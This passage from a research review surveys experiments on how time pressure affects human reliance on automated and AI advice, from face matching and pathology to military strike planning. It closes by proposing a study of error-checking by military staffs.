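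The switch rate is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. In the face-matching study, it rose from 14.8 per cent when people had ten seconds to 17.7 per cent when they had two. Hua and colleagues point out that people made more mistakes in their first answers when hurried, and so had more reason to switch. The rate could therefore rise even if people were no more willing to defer to the system.

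*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes switching to the AI's answer when it is correct from keeping one's own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Neither case covers a person who makes the same mistake as the AI from the start. Measuring how often people switch also requires an initial answer, and an officer who opens a finished target list has not given one.

The error detection rate comes closest to what a commander needs to know, but a reviewer can score 100 per cent by rejecting all advice. The rate therefore needs to be reported with how often reviewers reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) records both, along with how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

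Accurate systems make few errors, so an experiment with a realistic error rate gives each participant few chances to catch one. With two errors per condition, a participant can catch only 0, 50 or 100 per cent of them. Adding errors gives a steadier estimate but makes the system less realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions to radiologists were wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestions were wrong, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

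Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Swaroop and colleagues count advice as an error even when it is acceptable, if it is not the best available. By that standard, an officer who accepts a sound but slightly longer route to save twenty minutes has overrelied on the system, even if the choice was sensible.

It is easy to record how long someone spends checking advice, but that time is hard to interpret. In the study of persuasive explanations, people took longest when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive, but their decisions were no more accurate. Some programs also set a minimum time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants had to stay on each page for at least 20 seconds, so a time close to 20 seconds is little evidence of how carefully someone read. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that more checking generally goes with fewer errors, but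 some people followed wrong advice even after opening enough information to see that it was wrong. A chief of staff could likewise open the engineers' file, look at the page with the bridge's weight limit and still approve the route for vehicles that are too heavy.

In a working headquarters, the number of approvals and the minutes they take are the easiest figures to collect because software can log both automatically. An error detection rate is harder to calculate because someone has to go back and establish which recommendations were wrong. That count leaves out errors nobody discovers, so the calculated rate will tend to be too high.

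## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and automated advice

In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had less time to look changed their answers more often after seeing the system's advice, but they did not clearly accept more of its mistakes. These results are compatible, and the reasons why help to interpret the rest of the research, where experiments seem to contradict each other.

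### Two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces

The participants were 129 American adults recruited online. Each judged 78 pairs of photographs, 26 shown for two seconds, 26 for five and 26 for ten. For each pair, participants said whether the photographs showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. There was no time limit on answering. The real software behind the simulation had matched every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer on six of the pairs that were hardest for it to separate, two at each display time. The simulated system was therefore right 92.3 per cent of the time.

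People switched their answers on 14.8 per cent of pairs when they had ten seconds, 17.0 per cent when they had five and 17.7 per cent when they had two. The increases from ten seconds to five and from ten to two were both statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce increases that large.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every speed, because some gave up correct answers. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 31 per cent after the advice when people had ten seconds, 45 per cent with five seconds and 44 per cent with two. This is only weak evidence that time pressure increases overreliance, because each figure comes from just 258 judgements, and gaps this large would turn up about 29 per cent of the time if speed made no difference.

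Much of the rise in switching probably occurred because hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers. If their mistakes were independent of the system's, they would have disagreed with it on about 35 per cent of pairs at ten seconds and 39 per cent at two. That would mean they switched in about 42 per cent of disagreements at ten seconds. If they had been equally willing to switch at two seconds, they would have switched on about 16.5 per cent of all pairs, which accounts for more than half of the observed rise.

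Hurried people also gave fewer correct first answers, so bad advice had fewer to overturn. Counting overturned answers therefore misses part of the harm from time pressure. If a hurried analyst and the software both mistake a farm truck for a missile launcher, the analyst doesn't switch answers and the mistake goes through. Across first and final answers together, accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell as the time got shorter, and the drop was statistically significant.

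Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. When the system was right, they switched on 30 per cent of the pairs where they had been guessing and 7 per cent of those where they had felt sure. When it was wrong, they switched on 33 and 7 per cent, respectively. The photographs were no longer visible when the advice appeared, so participants could compare it only with their memory, whereas an officer can usually reopen the image if there is time.

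Hua and colleagues had run an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces. The results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that people did so well unaided that the system could do little to improve their performance.

### Luggage, medical images and uncrewed vehicles

Some earlier research suggested that time pressure could improve people's use of automated advice. In Rice and Keller (2009), people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as or better than the aid alone. A follow-up suggested that this benefit appears only when the target is hard to find.

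Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, looked for the same benefit in airport screening and did not find it. They gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of a bag, working alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a poor one. In one experiment the advice came before the person inspected the bag, and time pressure reduced accuracy with or without an aid. In the other, people inspected the bag first, and time pressure reduced accuracy only for those working alone. A shorter time did not improve performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

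The later luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues compared five seconds per bag with ten. Its 45 novices saw each bag through a small window that they moved with the mouse. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent with ten seconds and 83.7 per cent with five, and the aid did not clearly change the size of that loss. Overall, the aid lowered accuracy by two percentage points. But of the 18 mistakes each person saw the aid make, 16 were false alarms and only two were missed weapons. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether hurried screeners pass a dangerous bag because the software has cleared it.

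Rieger and Manzey also used a simulated medical search in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. According to Hua and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, but hurried people who had the aid also searched the images less. Searching less saves time when the aid is right, but makes people less likely to notice what it misses.

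*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, reports the civilian experiment closest to a military staff's work. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting the system's choice of vehicle, and had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Accurate use means both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so the drop in accuracy alone does not show that participants relied too much on the system.

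The experiment also tested greater transparency, meaning more information about how the system reached its advice. This made people more accurate overall but did not reduce the loss from time pressure. In related work, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that transparency helped people use advice more accurately and reach correct decisions faster. Explanations therefore don't always slow people down, though a hurried person may still not have time to read them.

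### Prescribing medicine to aliens

The strongest evidence that a deadline makes people accept more bad advice comes from a game used in experiments by Swaroop and colleagues. Participants played doctors who chose a medicine for each sick alien by working through a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, while others gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One timed the whole session and the other showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Participants could exceed that limit, but they would then have time to treat fewer patients.

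In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51 per cent without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after one block under time pressure, people kept working fast when the clocks were off, so the blocks without clocks were no longer a fair comparison. A staff that has learned to approve things quickly in an emergency may likewise keep the habit on a quiet day, though a twenty-minute game is weak evidence for that.

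The second experiment avoided this problem by giving 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with the clocks or without.

| | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Overreliance without clocks | Overreliance with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41 to 59 per cent was significant. Yet the average score, which gave half a point for a second-best medicine, hardly fell in either group that had the AI, while it fell by 0.15 among people working without it. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, compared with 0.51 for unaided people under time pressure, so people in a hurry had good reason to rely on it. The deadline therefore increased overreliance but also made the AI more useful.

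Another group received the AI's help at random, sometimes before answering, sometimes after and sometimes not at all. This group's overreliance was 50 per cent without time pressure and 44 per cent with it. Without time pressure, people relied more heavily on advice that came only some of the time, and adding time pressure did not increase that reliance.

Participants also differed a good deal in how much they overrelied on the AI, and those who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. The half who overrelied less did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone, even under time pressure. Personality questionnaires could not reliably identify these participants in advance.

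### Hotel reviews and tumour cells

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The task is very hard, and people working alone are right about 55 per cent of the time. Participants answered, saw a simple classifier's verdict and could then change their answers. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third also read an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

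Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three arrangements. In the first, each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In the second, each mistake also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it was given within 30 seconds. People already took about 30 seconds without a limit, but with the limit they took about 20, and their answers got slightly worse.

In the ChatGPT group, the time limit made people less likely to correct their own mistakes after good advice and less likely to keep a correct answer after bad advice. Both declines were significant. Hurried people seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead attribute the decline to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant described going along with its decision whenever there was a time limit. But heavier reliance alone would also have led people to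 take more of the AI's good advice. When the researchers modelled all the groups together, only the decline in resistance to bad advice was clear.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify whatever label the review had received, right or wrong, so its explanations deserve some suspicion. Without a time limit, they still helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Perhaps people sometimes recognised a wrong label because the argument for it was strained. Noticing this takes time, which would explain why the explanations stopped helping under time pressure. When people were threatened with losing money, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first answers, but their accuracy barely changed.

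Most of these participants were beginners at their tasks, but Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people who work in pathology for *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The pathology workers estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system's estimate beside the image. For half of the images, a clock counted down from ten seconds. The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25 per cent, the level needed for a common genetic test.

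In 19 of 280 cases without time pressure, and in 19 of 280 with it, a pathologist's first estimate was correct but the second, made with wrong AI advice, was wrong. The average weight that pathologists gave to the advice rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. In the cases where a correct estimate became a wrong one, the final estimate missed the true figure by an average of 19 percentage points without time pressure and 28 with it. These errors were therefore no more frequent under time pressure, but they may have been larger. The 19 cases in each group are too few to be sure of that. Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who make the same estimate twice, two weeks apart, do not always give the same answer.

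Two other papers draw on the same pathology experiment, so they are not independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* adds that people with more clinical experience gave the advice less weight. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the AI agreed with a pathologist's mistaken estimate. People followed the AI more closely when it agreed with them. This tendency appeared weaker under time pressure, though the researchers had expected it to be stronger.

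### Working from documents with a language model

Staff officers rarely get a single yes or no from a machine. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much more like staff work. Its 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in return for dropping lawsuits against it. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying their decision. They were given either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken about 20.

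The researchers also varied when participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It was available for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned points for making valid arguments, citing the documents and judging how far to trust them, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, against 2.75 for those who never had it. With 30 minutes, by contrast, people who had started without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who had started with it. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who had started alone, but only modestly improved those of people who had started with the chatbot. The extra time also did not help people who had started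 with the chatbot remember more of what the documents said.

If staff officers behave like the people in the experiment, an extra hour for checking may help them less when they began with a machine's summary, even an accurate one, than when they began with the reports. The experiment does not show whether people catch a language model's errors, because the researchers' own tests found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. With a less accurate model, early access might not have helped even the people who had 10 minutes.

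*Offloading Score* compared 20 programmers who had one hour with 20 who had four, and estimated what share of the steps AI tools had saved them. The estimate was 45 per cent with one hour and 31 per cent with four. The researchers had expected a difference in this direction and used it to test their measure. Those with less time reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less. People who handed over more of the work generally understood their own program less well afterwards, though a few used the AI to learn about unfamiliar code and understood it well. The two groups did not clearly differ on other measures, including how much AI-written code they kept and how hard they said they had worked.

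A participant in *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool that answers questions about research papers, also reported depending more on the AI and spending less time checking because time was short. This is one person's remark, and the study had no group without time pressure for comparison.

Looking things up without AI advice also helps less when people have to rush. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment where people answered medical questions from memory and then again with a search system for medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high pressure. Giving an officer access to the engineers' file on a bridge may therefore help little if the officer has two minutes to use it.

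### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. The table shows what each found when people had less time.

| Experiment | Shorter and longer time | When advice came | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, faces | 2 and 10 seconds | After a first answer | More switching, no clear rise in errors accepted |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 and 9 seconds | Before inspection | Lower accuracy with or without the aid |
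| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 and 9 seconds | After inspection | Lower accuracy only without the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 5 and 10 seconds | Before inspection | Lower accuracy, no sign of more dependence |
| Tatasciore and Loft, vehicles | 12 and 25 seconds | With the task | Less accurate use of advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60-second target and no clocks | With the task | More overreliance |
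| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60-second target and no clocks | After a first answer | Smaller, uncertain rise in overreliance |
| Haduong and Smith, reviews | 30-second limit and no limit | After a first answer | Less resistance to bad advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | 10-second countdown and none | Two weeks or more after a first answer | More weight on advice, no more correct answers overturned |
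| Zhi and colleagues, essays | 10 and 30 minutes | At the start, throughout or at the end | Early use of the chatbot became a benefit |

The strictness of the deadlines may explain some of the differences between these results, but not all of them. Rieger and colleagues suggest that they did not find the extra dependence seen in Rice's studies because those studies put people under much stronger pressure. However, limiting people to a two-second view of two faces, which they usually take five or six seconds to compare, produced no clear rise in accepted errors. The 30-second limit on hotel reviews took away almost no time but still weakened people's resistance to bad advice, apparently because a visible clock makes people hurry even when they don't need to.

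The kind of deadline may matter as well as its length. Most of these experiments set a time limit for each item, whereas a pathologist or a targeting officer usually has many items to finish by a certain hour. Hua and colleagues cite research in which an overall limit did more harm than a limit on each item, and suggest testing an overall limit in face matching.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the work it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and co-workers in which people answered first and saw the AI's advice afterwards. Cutting the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, while cutting the time for reconsidering usually reduced it, presumably because keeping the first answer was easiest. When people see the recommendation on the screen before they answer, the easiest thing is to accept it, so a hurried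 officer may be sticking with a default in both cases.

The reliability of the system explains some of the findings. In the later luggage experiment, the aid was right less often than people working alone, so they would have gained little by following it more. In the alien game, the AI scored far better than hurried people did alone, and people who saw its advice first relied on it more. The hotel-review experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because time pressure made people worse at resisting the advice even though half of it was wrong. However, Haduong and Smith had not told participants how accurate the classifier was.

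Task difficulty fits the evidence on reliance better. Hua and colleagues found a significant effect only after they moved to harder faces, and people were much more willing to change their answers when they had been guessing. The later luggage task was fairly easy, and its participants did not rely more on the advice. Having less time makes any task harder, so part of the apparent effect of deadlines may be the ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure. Difficulty is a weaker predictor of whether people will accept more wrong advice, because people who are unsure also accept more correct advice.

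The order in which people see advice and make their own judgement is the factor with the most direct support, though that support is weaker than it first appears. In the alien game, hurried people who saw the advice first overrelied on it 59 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for those who answered first, a significant difference. It is less certain that the deadline increased overreliance more in the advice-first group. Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points in that group and by 8 in the other, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about nine points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Rieger and Manzey's luggage results show a similar pattern. However, Haduong and Smith's participants always answered first, and time pressure still weakened their resistance to bad advice.

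A negative result is weaker evidence when participants see few system errors. Participants saw only two errors at each speed in the face experiment. The system in the hotel experiment was wrong on four of every eight reviews, and another experiment's system gave bad or second-best advice on two of every five aliens. These last two experiments could detect a change in overreliance more easily, and both did, but their systems were worse than any a headquarters should use. In the later luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues found no sign of extra dependence even though each participant saw 18 errors, but the experiment had only 45 participants, split between the two speeds.

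The pathology experiment found 19 overturned answers out of 280 at each speed, but an experiment of that size would usually miss a true rise from 7 to 10 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise would require about 1,350 judgements at each speed, and more if the same few people made them all. On a list of 600 proposed targets, the same rise would mean 18 more correct judgements overturned by the software.

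## Experiments with military personnel and strike-planning tasks

The pathology workers judged the kind of image they see at work. Few researchers have tested soldiers on tasks similar to their own work, and fewer still have also varied how much time the soldiers had. Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels did both in a series of simulated drone attacks, and an American experiment from 2009 gave a military planning task to mostly civilian participants. Neither study gives much support to the idea that short deadlines make soldiers accept more bad advice, partly because neither was well suited to detecting such an effect.

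### Four seconds to decide on an attack

In the first Brussels study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play a radar game on a grid of 2,500 squares. One hundred of the squares each represented ten allied soldiers, and in two thirds of the rounds another square showed an enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allied soldiers died. Attacking killed the enemy, but was likely to kill allies too if fewer than five empty squares separated them from the target. The cadets sometimes worked alone, sometimes with processed information about the enemy and the risk to allies, and sometimes with a recommendation to attack or hold fire.

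*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes a later version of the experiment in which the AI was either aggressive or conservative. The AI's advice influenced what cadets did in the morally difficult rounds, and they reported feeling less responsible when either kind of AI helped them.

The group then added time pressure in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-six cadets and officers, with an average age of 26, played drone operators. Each scenario described the enemy forces present and the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure. Participants had 15 seconds to choose in half of the rounds and 4 seconds in the rest, and they worked both with and without an AI. The AI's recommendation appeared after they had looked at the scenario but before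 they chose. If they ran out of time, the next round began.

A third of the scenarios clearly called for an attack and a third clearly called for holding fire. The rest were dilemmas, in which an attack would remove an enemy but might harm civilians, while holding fire might cost allied lives. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the clear attack scenarios, 1.8 per cent of the clear no-attack scenarios and about 60 per cent of the dilemmas.

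Those rates combine the fast and slow rounds, with and without the AI. The type of scenario is the only significant influence on attacks that the paper reports. In the clear scenarios, the deadline can't have caused many mistakes. Participants held fire in only 4.2 per cent of the scenarios that called for an attack, so even if all of those mistakes had come in the four-second rounds, the error rate there would have been about 8 per cent. The deadline could have had a larger effect in the dilemmas, but they have no agreed right answer, so a change in the attack rate would not have shown whether anyone had followed bad advice.

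Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the shorter deadline, and also when they had the AI. After seeing a picture of the outcome, they rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible). The average was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with four. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3. The average was 75.2 when participants worked alone and 69.1 when they had the AI. These differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale.

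Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as evidence that hurried people rely too much on automation. That evidence is indirect at best, since even an officer who ignored the AI may feel less responsible for a rushed decision because there was no time to make a better one.

A follow-up preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested overreliance more directly by making the AI's advice obviously wrong in some rounds. Cadets and officers again decided, under high or low time pressure, whether to bomb a position. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure did not increase this effect or, on its own, significantly change participants' decisions.

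This is the most relevant result from military participants, and it goes against the expected effect. It also differs from the result of Tatasciore and Loft's civilian vehicle-assignment experiment, in which hurried people caught fewer of the system's errors, according to Salatino and colleagues. The kind of error may explain the difference. If the AI recommends bombing a position with no enemy in it, a person can see the mistake at a glance, and extra seconds help little. A deadline can do more harm when the person has to open another file to find the error, as with the weak bridge.

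Participants in the preprint also reported feeling less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. This suggests they noticed at least some of the bad recommendations, including some they may have followed anyway.

To select dilemmas for the 2025 experiment, the researchers first had five officers sort 128 situations that varied in the importance of the target and the likely damage and losses. The officers rated 55 of them as morally demanding. Another five officers said whether they would attack in each of those 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, these officers chose to attack 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the experiment's 36 participants. Five officers are too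 few to set a standard, and the two groups may not have judged exactly the same scenarios. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful about applying results from cadets to experienced officers.

### Replanning a missile strike in ninety seconds

The American experiment used a task closer to planning. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) asked people to plan a strike with Tomahawk cruise missiles by matching missiles on several ships to a list of missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Among plans that met those requirements, the better ones covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting, and drew on ships due back in port soon. There were more missions than missiles, so every plan left some missions uncovered.

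Planners could do the matching by hand or ask the software for a plan. They knew that the software's plan always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best one available.

Few of the participants had planned a strike before. Boussemart and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and analysed data from 16 because software faults spoiled the data from the other two. One participant was an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to designing flight plans with a computer.

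Everyone did the task twice. In one version, they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' order of priority after three and a half minutes, and the planners had ninety seconds to redo their work. The odds of calling on the software more often were twice as high in the version with new orders. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio ran from 1.16 to 3.42, so the true increase could be slight or large. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the versions.

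The researchers also checked whether participants changed strategy by tracking sequences of mouse actions, such as browsing the missiles, evaluating one and selecting it. Three common sequences covered about 85 per cent of what they did, and none became significantly more or less frequent under time pressure. With 16 participants, only a large shift would have been easy to detect.

Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to time pressure. They found that people used the software about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both versions, so it is unlikely that one was harder from the start. But the new orders also required a second plan, which gave people another reason to ask for help. Giving the same orders with five minutes left would have separated the effect of having less time from that of starting again.

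The experiment can't show overreliance either, because the software never proposed a missile that was unsuitable for its mission. At worst, someone who accepted its plan got an adequate plan instead of a better one, which was often worthwhile under time pressure. The best score in that version came from a participant who trusted the software, called up its plan after the new orders and then reassigned two missiles.

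Other participants refused to use the software because they did not know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand. They seemed to have the most trouble when the orders changed. Several people said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. A short deadline can therefore keep people from using a helpful tool, especially if they have had little practice with it. The Air Force officer had years of such practice and accepted a plan that was good enough.

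The form of automated help may matter as much as the deadline. Salatino and colleagues (2023) report that in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), people using highly reliable automation made fewer correct decisions when the system recommended a decision than when it only supplied information. They add that recommendations clearly help when they are right, so the disadvantage comes from the cases in which the system is wrong.

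That comparison was between kinds of support, not deadlines, so it can't show that time pressure makes recommendations riskier. But it gives a hurried headquarters a reason to consider software that marks each bridge's weight limit and lets an engineer choose the route, instead of software that supplies a finished route.

### Soldiers who turn down the machine's advice

Two studies from 2026 show that military personnel don't automatically defer to AI, although neither measures the effect of a deadline. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people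 of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed that advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

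Military training may explain some of that gap, but the comparison can't establish it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, and people had become more used to AI tools in that time. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice answers correct, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this difference, because five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

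The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, about the same as civilians. They treat this as a measure of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use automated advice even when it is right. The figure probably overstates this aversion, because the calculation covers 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed.

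Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. The researchers combined the time limit with hidden wings and tails to make the task harder, and they did not report a separate result for time.

The Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close replica of an AI system that helps to select targets. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments (Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

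Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is one study with clear limits. The study compared the effects of the information's source and level of detail, but not of the time available. Approval rates are also a poor measure of checking, because a soldier who rejects an AI's target may not have examined the evidence any more closely than one who accepts it.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of people rejecting correct advice. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

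### How these tasks differ from staff work

A participant with four seconds can read a few figures and press a button. A staff with a short deadline usually still has minutes or hours, but it can make fewer checks. In two hours, the chief of staff could send an engineer to look up the bridge, ask a brigade whether its fuel estimate is current and have someone compare the route with a neighbouring division's, while twenty minutes may be enough for only one of these. The drone and aircraft tasks can't measure this loss of checks because participants had nothing to look up, however long they were given.

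The participants also decided alone, whereas in a headquarters several officers read different parts of an order. Colleagues may catch one another's mistakes, but each may also assume that someone else has done the checking. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and they suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An officer who accepted bad advice because of such a procedure would not be showing personal bias.

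The advice was also simple. An operator who sees "attack" on the screen knows which claim to judge. An order from a language model may contain several hundred claims about units, roads, times and supplies, most of them correct. The reviewer first has to notice which ones need checking, and then usually corrects the order instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. The missile planners could edit the software's plan in this way, but it contained no serious mistakes. Participants in the civilian essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues had longer documents, but their chatbot did not misrepresent any of them.

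A real staff would not necessarily do worse than the people in these experiments, because its members know the subject, can ask for help and will have to live with the result. But they are also tired, have other work to do and may have a commander waiting for the order. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and mid- and late-career officers. Staff exercises include many of these people and conditions, but without a comparison group they can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

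### An experiment with real staffs

A better test would give many staffs the same flawed order and vary only the time they have to check it. Each staff could have six serving officers in their usual roles. They would receive the forty-page order and the files it should agree with, including the higher headquarters' order, the engineers' bridge data and recent images of the proposed targets.

The researchers would plant ten errors in the order, all of which the team could find with the material it had. A careful reader could spot some of them, such as two battalions using the same road at the same hour. To find another, a weak bridge, someone would have to open the engineers' file. A clinic missing from the target map would test whether officers look for things the order does not mention.

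A long document would also avoid the shortage of errors that limited the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues. An order with 500 separate claims could contain ten errors, giving each team ten chances to find one, and still have an error rate of only 2 per cent.

A pilot group could measure how long a careful check takes. Each team would then check one order with that much time and a different order with a third of it. Half of the teams would have the short deadline first, and the two sessions would be on different days, because people in the alien-medicine game kept rushing after the clocks were removed. The researchers would also have to vary which order went with which deadline, in case one order was easier to check.

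To find out whether AI makes a difference, the researchers could give all the teams identical orders but tell half that a language model had written them and the other half that another staff had. If the short deadline reduced checking equally in both groups, the problem would be haste in general. A larger drop among teams told that a model wrote the orders would show that officers treat AI advice differently when short of time.

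The main result would be the error detection rate, reported with the number of correct passages that officers made worse. A record of which files each officer opened, and when, would help explain the result. A team that missed the bridge's weight limit because nobody opened the engineers' file needed more time or a clearer division of work, but more time might not have helped if someone read the limit and approved the route anyway.

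Such an experiment would need more officers than most laboratories can recruit. If teams found 60 per cent of the errors with the longer deadline and 45 per cent with the shorter one, and differed only modestly in skill, about 18 teams, or 108 officers, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a further 15-point loss that occurs only when officers believe an AI wrote the order would take more than 60 teams, or nearly 400 officers. An army could reach those numbers over several years by planting errors in the orders that staffs check during exercises. It would need to assign the deadlines at random and keep the errors out of anything the units would carry out.

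## Why several hurried reviewers can miss the same error

Several officers may approve an order before it reaches the chief of staff. Suppose that the operations officer, the engineer and the logistics officer each initial the order that sends the tank battalion over the bridge. The operations officer skims the route, assuming that the engineer will check the bridges. The engineer is also short of time and reads only a one-page summary, which names the road but not the bridge. The logistics officer has initialled fifty such orders without finding a mistake and spends only a minute on this one. The headquarters records three approvals in fifteen minutes but not what each officer checked, so the chief of staff cannot tell from the record that nobody checked the bridge.

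### What a second reviewer adds

In the earlier invented example, a hurried reviewer caught nine of the 30 errors in a list of 600 items, or 30 per cent, and let 21 pass. A second reviewer who is just as hurried but works independently catches 30 per cent of the remaining 21, so 14.7 pass on average. If the second reviewer relies on the first, 21 still pass.

Most pairs probably fall in between. Suppose each reviewer tries a little less hard because the other is there, and catches 22.5 per cent of errors instead of 30. If they still work independently, 18 errors pass. The second review still helps, but only about half as much as it would if each reviewer caught 30 per cent.

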